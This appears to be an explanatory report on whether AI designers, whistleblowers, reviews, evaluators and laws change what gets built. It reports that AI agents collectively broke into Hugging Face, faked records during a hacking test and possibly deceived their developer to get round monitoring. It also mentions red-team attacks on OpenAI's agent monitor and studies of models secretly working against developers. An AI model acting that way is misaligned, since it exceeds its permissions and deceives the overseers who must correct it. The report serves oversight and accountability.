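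*Many hands make many fingers to point* (Slota, Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern from 26 interviews with people in AI research, law and policy. The interviewees described the problem of many hands, and thought that users who don't understand a system cannot challenge it. Because the sample includes lawyers and policy specialists, the study is weaker evidence of how designers see their own duty. Cisco, a technology company, funded the research.

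The largest set of interviews took place in 2020 and 2021 with 63 employees of a multinational technology company, from recent graduates to senior staff. Asked who was responsible for AI, some said everyone, some wanted a named owner for each part, and some did not know. Several complained that colleagues discussed responsibility only after something had gone wrong, and then accused each other. Some wanted an ethics committee, but others worried that engineers would then leave ethics to it. Interviewees recommended further interviewees, so people interested in ethics may be overrepresented in the sample.

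All of these interviews predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of the studies focused on the companies that now train the most capable models. The interviews also record what people say about their work, which may differ from what they do. More recent research by Tricia Griffin, a co-author of *Excuses, excuses*, draws on interviews with more than 40 developers. According to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she found that a developer who objects to a task can quit, blow the whistle, or comply badly, for example by claiming the task is technically impossible.

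### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (*exit*) or stay and try to change it (*voice*). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so more likely to speak up. Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

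Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War often kept their posts, and their superiors came to tolerate their objections as predictable and discount them. He also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose product affects everyone. Unlike a shopper who changes brands, an AI researcher who resigns still has to live with the effects of the company's models. That is a reason to stay and argue, or to resign publicly and argue from outside.

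Two OpenAI employees tried voice months before the July break-in. They warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter from twenty House Democrats that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The legislators took this account from The New York Times, so their letter is a secondhand source. If the account is accurate, the employees had identified a weakness that OpenAI later conceded, and people with authority heard the warning but chose the schedule. That fits Perrow's emphasis on power better than Vaughan's on culture.

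More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies used voice together that July by signing an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. A joint letter avoids much of the replaceability problem, because it is harder for a company to replace hundreds of critics at once than one, and a slowdown that covers every company leaves no rival to do the work instead. A shared slowdown also makes the letter easier to sign, since no signatory's employer would have to slow down alone.

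In September Jacob Coxon combined exit and voice by resigning from Anthropic and explaining why in public. He said that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him a few days earlier. The reaction was quick. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described talks on a law that would make developers show they were taking reasonable precautions.

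It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Senator Amy Klobuchar said she was "continuing" to work towards an agreement, which suggests the talks began before his resignation. Senator Marsha Blackburn opened a newspaper column with his warning (Blackburn, 2026, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*), but then promoted bills on child safety, deepfakes and electricity prices, at least one of which she had drafted months earlier. Coxon seems to have brought attention to proposals that already existed. President Trump, whose signature any such law would normally need, said the same week that existing powers were adequate.

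### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, around the beginning of October. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. Balesni had been arguing that companies should agree not to build models that hide the kind of written reasoning investigators used to follow the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

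On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation and knew the three. Greenblatt denies being the source. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in some of their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

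| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidential information** | They never shared any outside the company | They broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, more than once |
| **Signal** | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice, and OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason for the dismissals | OpenAI had not approved the app, but its use was not the only reason |
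| **An executive's inbox** | OpenAI told Wang that this was why it dismissed her. She had asked for someone to remove her access, opened one email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| **Reasons given** | Nothing in writing | The investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter describes, but individual cases are private |

OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that they had supported the three researchers' work and agreed that models' reasoning should stay readable. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details in public.

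Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. If the messages have disappeared, the researchers cannot use them to show that they shared no trade secrets. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, but it could explain which rule each person broke without revealing any, and by late October it had not done so. It also said that Wang's access was not a problem, which leaves unclear what the problem was.

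The effect on other employees does not depend on OpenAI's motive. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but it is plausible, because people can't be sure they are following a rule when they don't know what it forbids. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with outside auditors. These would protect trade secrets as well as employees, and an employer that intends to dismiss people for breaking a rule has a duty to tell them the rule first.

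### What protects a whistleblower

American law gives people in this position little help. No single federal law protects whistleblowers, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and training a dangerous model may not break any law.

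California's SB 53, an AI safety law, protects some warnings about legal but dangerous activity, but only if the danger is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer's warning that a booking agent might lose the records of two hundred patients would probably not meet that threshold.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies. He introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to fast-track his own bill in late September. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November and would cover current and former employees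 and independent contractors. The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Even a good law would leave two difficulties. The first is that employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have almost no way to check. The second is that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to the government or to their own managers. The three researchers' dispute is largely about conversations with a nonprofit organisation, so it is uncertain whether Grassley's bill would have helped them.

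People also stay silent because speaking out could lose them money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

### How to tell whether anyone made a difference

Coxon became famous and three researchers lost their jobs, but neither fact shows whether AI became safer. A company can dismiss someone whose protest succeeded, and it can praise a critic without changing what it does. To show that an individual changed an outcome, an investigator would need a decision that changed, evidence that the person's objection was one reason for the change, and some sign that the change lasted and that another company didn't do what the first had decided against.

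Few well-known cases pass all of these tests. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Orr and Davis call the episode a "neat and tidy anomaly", and even this success was partial. The employees changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

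Kokotajlo's refusal passes more of them, because he objected to a specific contract term and the company gave way soon after the term became public. A single employer could grant what he wanted without losing ground to a rival. Designers probably have the best chance of winning demands like this, such as a further test, a narrower set of permissions or a fairer contract.

Famous protests are a poor sample of engineers' objections, because an engineer who privately persuades her manager to postpone a release doesn't make the news, and neither does one who tries and fails. A company could learn more by recording every safety objection for a year and what happened next. Suppose managers postponed 10 of the 40 releases that staff objected to, and 2 of 40 others. The difference would suggest that objections work, though staff would also object more often to riskier releases, which managers might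 have postponed anyway. Written reasons for each decision would help to show whether the objection or the risk itself led to the delay.

In one case from 2026, two OpenAI employees gave warnings about monitoring, and the company's records could show whether executives considered these warnings and rejected them to keep to the schedule. If they did, the employees failed to change the decision, but they also showed that a designer could see the weakness in time.

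Balesni's campaign will be easier to judge from outside. OpenAI says it agrees that preserving readable reasoning needs a commitment from the whole industry. If the leading companies make that commitment and follow it in their next models, he may have changed how people build AI, even though he no longer works at OpenAI. Confirming his influence would require evidence from the companies' internal discussions, because several of their leaders had already signed a paper in 2025 that made the same case.

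## Do attempts at responsible design change what gets built?

Balesni and the colleagues who warned about monitoring had to persuade managers who could ignore or dismiss them. Sociologists have mostly looked for remedies that depend less on individual courage. They try to change the routines for funding projects, approving them and setting their release dates. Value sensitive design is one such routine for product teams. Others are meant for research funders, laboratories, companies and legislatures, and the best-documented of these stopped an experiment.

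### The balloon that stayed on the ground

The British research project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) began in 2010 to study whether people could cool the earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanoes do. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the engineers also planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump a little water up a hose. People objected to what the equipment might lead to, though nobody thought the water itself was dangerous.

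The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main funder, would not let the flight go ahead until an outside panel had reviewed it. The panel asked five questions:

1. Had the team identified the risks of the test, and were they acceptable?
2. Did the test comply with the regulations?
3. Had the team explained clearly what the project was for?
4. Had it described possible future uses, and arranged to keep reviewing them?
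5. Had it planned how to find out what the public and interested groups thought?

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on the first two and asked for more work on the other three. The council postponed the flight that September, a few weeks before it was due, and campaign groups demanded that it cancel the test. The following spring the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called the flight off. His reasons were that Britain had no rules for experiments of this kind and that two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on related technology. Most of the team had not heard about the application until a year after starting work.

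Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, used the case to work out what a responsible project would do. They named four parts:

- *Anticipation* means asking what else might happen, including uses the designers don't intend. For SPICE, this meant asking what people would do with a hose that worked.
- *Reflexivity* means that researchers examine their own assumptions and interests, such as a patent.
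- *Inclusion* means consulting people outside the project while their views can still affect it.
- *Responsiveness* means being able and willing to change course because of what the first three turn up.

The fourth part matters most here because a team can hold workshops and publish scenarios for years without changing what it builds. SPICE is unusual because its funder was willing to wait for the answers.

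The case is still a mixed success. Owen and Macnaghten helped set up and run the review, so they were partly judging their own work. The patent might have ended the test without any review, although the review gave people a reason to ask about issues like patents. The laboratory and computer work continued. In 2025 another British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, agreed to fund several small outdoor experiments on cooling the climate, so the pause did not settle whether such experiments should take place.

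A review of this kind addresses the problem Winner and Beck described, in which a technology is introduced before anyone has had to justify its purpose. It does much less about competition. An AI company usually has customers waiting and rivals about to release similar products, while the SPICE team had neither.

### Questions that a risk assessment leaves out

The American scholar Sheila Jasanoff had made a related proposal in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). She argued that governments rely too heavily on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which give most weight to whatever analysts can measure. She wanted officials to examine the unknown and the uncertain as well, under four headings: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

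*Framing* concerns what people take the problem to be. Hospital managers who think the problem is the cost of clerks will buy a booking agent, but they might hire another clerk if they think the problem is that patients can't get through on the telephone. *Vulnerability* concerns who is likely to be hurt and why, and *distribution* concerns who gains and who loses. *Learning* is harder than it sounds, because people draw different lessons from the same event. The hospital may record that a caller hung up, while the caller would say that the agent couldn't understand her.

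Asking these questions could expose false assumptions of the kind Downer studied, and would bring in people like the California farmworkers. But Jasanoff offers topics for discussion without saying what officials should do with the answers. An agency could ask all four questions and still make the choice it would have made anyway, and studies comparing agencies that asked them with agencies that didn't are hard to find.

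### Social scientists at the laboratory bench

Erik Fisher, of Arizona State University, studied whether asking such questions every week changes technical work. He first spent almost three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. From 2009 his programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, sent ten doctoral students into twenty laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. Each student compared two laboratories and typically spent twelve weeks in each.

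The students met regularly with researchers to discuss a decision the researcher was then making, rather than to lecture about ethics. They asked what the opportunity was, what considerations affected it, what the alternatives were, and what each might lead to. For instance, a chemist choosing a catalyst might list its price and purity. If the student asked whether anything else mattered, the chemist might mention that it was toxic and start to consider another.

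Fisher called this *midstream modulation* because it happens after a funder has approved the research and before there is a product to regulate. Reports from the programme describe small changes. Researchers who made carbon nanotubes tried a different catalyst, and others changed how they handled or threw away hazardous materials. Some researchers thought the conversations also improved the science, which may be why they tolerated the interruptions.

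This is better evidence than most of the field has, because someone was present before and after each decision, but it has weaknesses. The heads of the laboratories had agreed to take part, so they were probably more open to the idea than most. Twelve weeks is too short to see whether a new habit lasts. The people who reported changes had often been hoping for them. Some changes might also have happened anyway, such as a chemist dropping a toxic catalyst.

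The method is well suited to catching the drift that Vaughan found at NASA, because a visitor who hasn't yet learned to accept a damaged seal may ask why everyone else does. It is also suited to catching the careless assumptions about users that interested Akrich. It can do little about decisions made above the laboratory. None of the visitors could change what the funder wanted, and a similar visitor at an AI company could help an engineer choose safer permissions for an agent but could not move the launch date.

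### The people who own ethics

Technology companies have tried a more permanent version of the visitor by giving employees the job of dealing with ethics. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed such people for *Owning Ethics* (2019) and called them *ethics owners*. They found that these employees had to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley:

- *Meritocracy*: talented engineers can work out the right answer for themselves, so outsiders have little to teach them.
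- *Technological solutionism*: a tool, a test or a checklist can solve an ethical problem.
- *Market fundamentalism*: ethical measures are welcome as long as they don't cost the company too much business.

An ethics owner who wants a company to test its face-recognition software for racial bias can argue that engineers can build the test, that it produces a score, and that a fairer product may sell better. An ethics owner who thinks the company shouldn't sell face recognition to the police has no similar arguments to offer. Metcalf and his co-authors worried that companies would come to treat having a procedure as proof that they had acted well.

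They did not conclude that the work was useless, and the bias test might spare somebody a wrongful arrest. The study, like the interviews with engineers described earlier, did not measure whether the companies' products improved. But it does explain why appointing an ethics owner only partly solves the problem of many hands. Everyone knows whose job ethics is, but that person usually can't stop anything. Dennis Thompson wanted overseers to be independent of the people they watch, whereas an ethics owner reports to those people.

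### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

A written policy might give safety staff more influence, because they can point to a promise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) assesses the strength of one such promise, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published it in April 2025 to explain how it would handle models capable of causing severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

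The method comes from the sociologist Jenny Davis, a co-author of the study, who classifies objects by how strongly they push people towards an action. A car that chimes until the driver puts on a seat belt *requests* the belt, while one that won't start without it *demands* it. Objects can also *encourage*, *discourage*, *refuse* or *allow* an action. Coggins and colleagues applied these terms to the policy's clauses, then compared the risks the policy covers with 24 categories of risk that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled from published work.

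| How the framework treats the risk | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities |
| Requests some research | 3 | AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes |
| Only allows evaluation | 18 | Discrimination; overreliance; risks from several agents interacting |
| Demands evaluation | 0 | |

The count of 18 is less serious than it looks because OpenAI tests for bias and other harms under different policies, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge. The position of the last example is more significant. Fifteen months after OpenAI published the framework, hundreds of its agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised to evaluate the category that covered their hacking ability, but not the one that covered their cooperation.

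The study's other main finding is that the chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the safeguards recommended by an internal Safety Advisory Group, or decide without the group. The framework explicitly states that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys it. The chief executive decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, with advice from people he appoints, so he can largely choose how strictly the requirement binds him.

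Coggins and colleagues overreach in three places. They say the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability, because OpenAI dropped that level after saying it had played no part in the company's decisions. By their own definitions, "allows" would be a better word. They also say the chief executive, Sam Altman, jointly leads the board's safety committee, but he had left it in September 2024. And they argue that the policy cannot demand anything because it is only a PDF file, but that is true of every company policy, so it doesn't distinguish strict policies from loose ones.

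They are right that the promise depends on outside enforcement. Since their study, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have become possible enforcers. When they let OpenAI restructure as a company, they obtained 20 concessions, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains. The most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when they decide on safety and security. This addresses the commercial pressure that the other remedies leave alone, if an attorney general can find out how the directors reached a decision.

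The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model, much as Anthropic's 2026 rewrite takes competitors into account. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk has not risen meaningfully, and stay more careful than the rival. An outsider could check whether OpenAI announced the change, but would need inside information from both companies to check the other two conditions.

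### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised that their companies would take in *embedded evaluators*, people from other organisations who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They had said that evaluators should publish without the companies' editorial control. But on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

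The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models could take the method to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work. But the training details that a company most wants to hide are often the ones that show whether the model is safe.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out their terms in detail.

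| Evaluator | Task | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with company computers, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| **SecureBio** at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | A narrow investigation | Needs approval to publish |
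| **Apollo Research** at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may speak to |
| **METR** at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
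| **Transluce** at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with selected models and documents | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| **Goodfire** at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which neither party has defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Anthropic's chief executive promised, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. OpenAI's arrangements let outsiders see much more than before, but they fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked these arrangements to a different commitment, the voluntary AI safety accord it had signed at the White House.

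The rules on talking to OpenAI staff may matter most. Suppose an engineer tells someone from Apollo that a manager ignored an alert. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Few employees will volunteer bad news under these rules, so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their dealings with outsiders.

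None of OpenAI's four evaluators can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. This is a serious gap because the public account of the Hugging Face break-in still lacks staff messages. The evaluators will learn a lot about the models but little about OpenAI's decisions. They also won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

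Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent inquiry would not leave OpenAI the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The title's claim is too strong for Apollo, which can publish two reports and describe everything it was unable to assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe these gaps "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Readers who know what an evaluator could not see are less likely to assume that a short report means the evaluator found few problems.

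Money and the need for goodwill also limit evaluators' independence. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Other evaluators have argued against such ties in an open letter. Nonprofit evaluators face a milder version of this pressure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it fought, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim. METR had also let companies leave that exercise without a public announcement.

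Even so, METR has published unfavorable findings about its hosts. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey (METR, 2026). In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

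Neither result shows that a model changed. A company can repair a weakness in a monitor, though, and OpenAI wants evaluators to allow time for this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix a problem before the evaluator makes it public. That rule is sensible for a security hole, but it would be a bad one for a finding that the company had ignored its own staff, because the company could use the time only to get the report changed.

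Embedded evaluators can overcome the structural secrecy that Vaughan described if they are allowed to read staff's internal messages. They can also tell the managers in MacKenzie's certainty trough how little a test proves when it finds no problems. They cannot relieve the pressure to launch, because they only advise and publish, and the company decides whether to launch.

### What the law requires

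Voluntary access can end when a company tires of it. Several governments have therefore made some disclosure compulsory.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union**, AI Act | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Test the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, and report serious incidents |
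| **California**, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **New York**, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident |

These laws are stronger on reporting than on audits. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any. The European code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models unless a similar model has already passed or no qualified evaluator is available. House Bill 3506, introduced in Illinois in 2025, would require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocol,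 a check missing from OpenAI's four agreements.

California's law answers part of Coggins and colleagues' complaint. A developer that breaks its own published framework can now face a penalty, which gives its promises some legal force. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is very little to companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations. The European maximum is more serious, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million.

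Another problem with punishing companies for breaking their own rules is that it rewards them for writing vague ones. A developer in California can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's law, the loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so that clause would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that faked records during a hacking test met that description. A law that covered near misses would be more useful, since aviation learned a great deal from studying problems on flights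 that landed safely.

Reporting laws deal best with scattered warnings, like the Therac-25 burns. They also shift some of the burden of proof, as Beck wanted, and California's protects some of the employees who give warnings. They do little about accidents that nobody recognises as accidents. California also sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The public may learn more about OpenAI's decisions from the evidence in that case than from the incident reports.

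### How to measure success

Counting the designs, permissions and launch dates that changed because of a review would measure the effect of these remedies better than counting the documents most of them produce. To make this possible, a developer could write down its plan for each project, including the release date and safeguards, before the review starts and give a copy to someone outside the company. Anyone could then compare the plan with what the company released.

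Some plans would have changed without reviewers, so a study of their effect needs a comparison group. A company with twelve projects and enough reviewers for six could choose by lot which six get reviewers first, then compare them with the six still waiting. The same design would work for Fisher's visitors or for a funder's reviews. Serious accidents are too rare for twelve projects to show a difference in them, but there might be a measurable difference in how quickly staff stop a test after a warning.

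It is also possible to estimate how many problems the evaluators miss. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose two teams examine the same model separately. The first finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, of which 6 are on both lists. If the teams really worked independently, the estimated total is:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different problems, so about four remain. If the lists had hardly overlapped, the estimate would have been much higher, and the company would have had good reason to delay the release.

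This estimate is too low if both teams have the same blind spot. A problem that only unapproved employees know about will appear on neither list, so the formula cannot count it. OpenAI could find out how much its restrictions hide by giving one team the access Altman promised and the other access under the present terms, then counting the problems that only the first team found.
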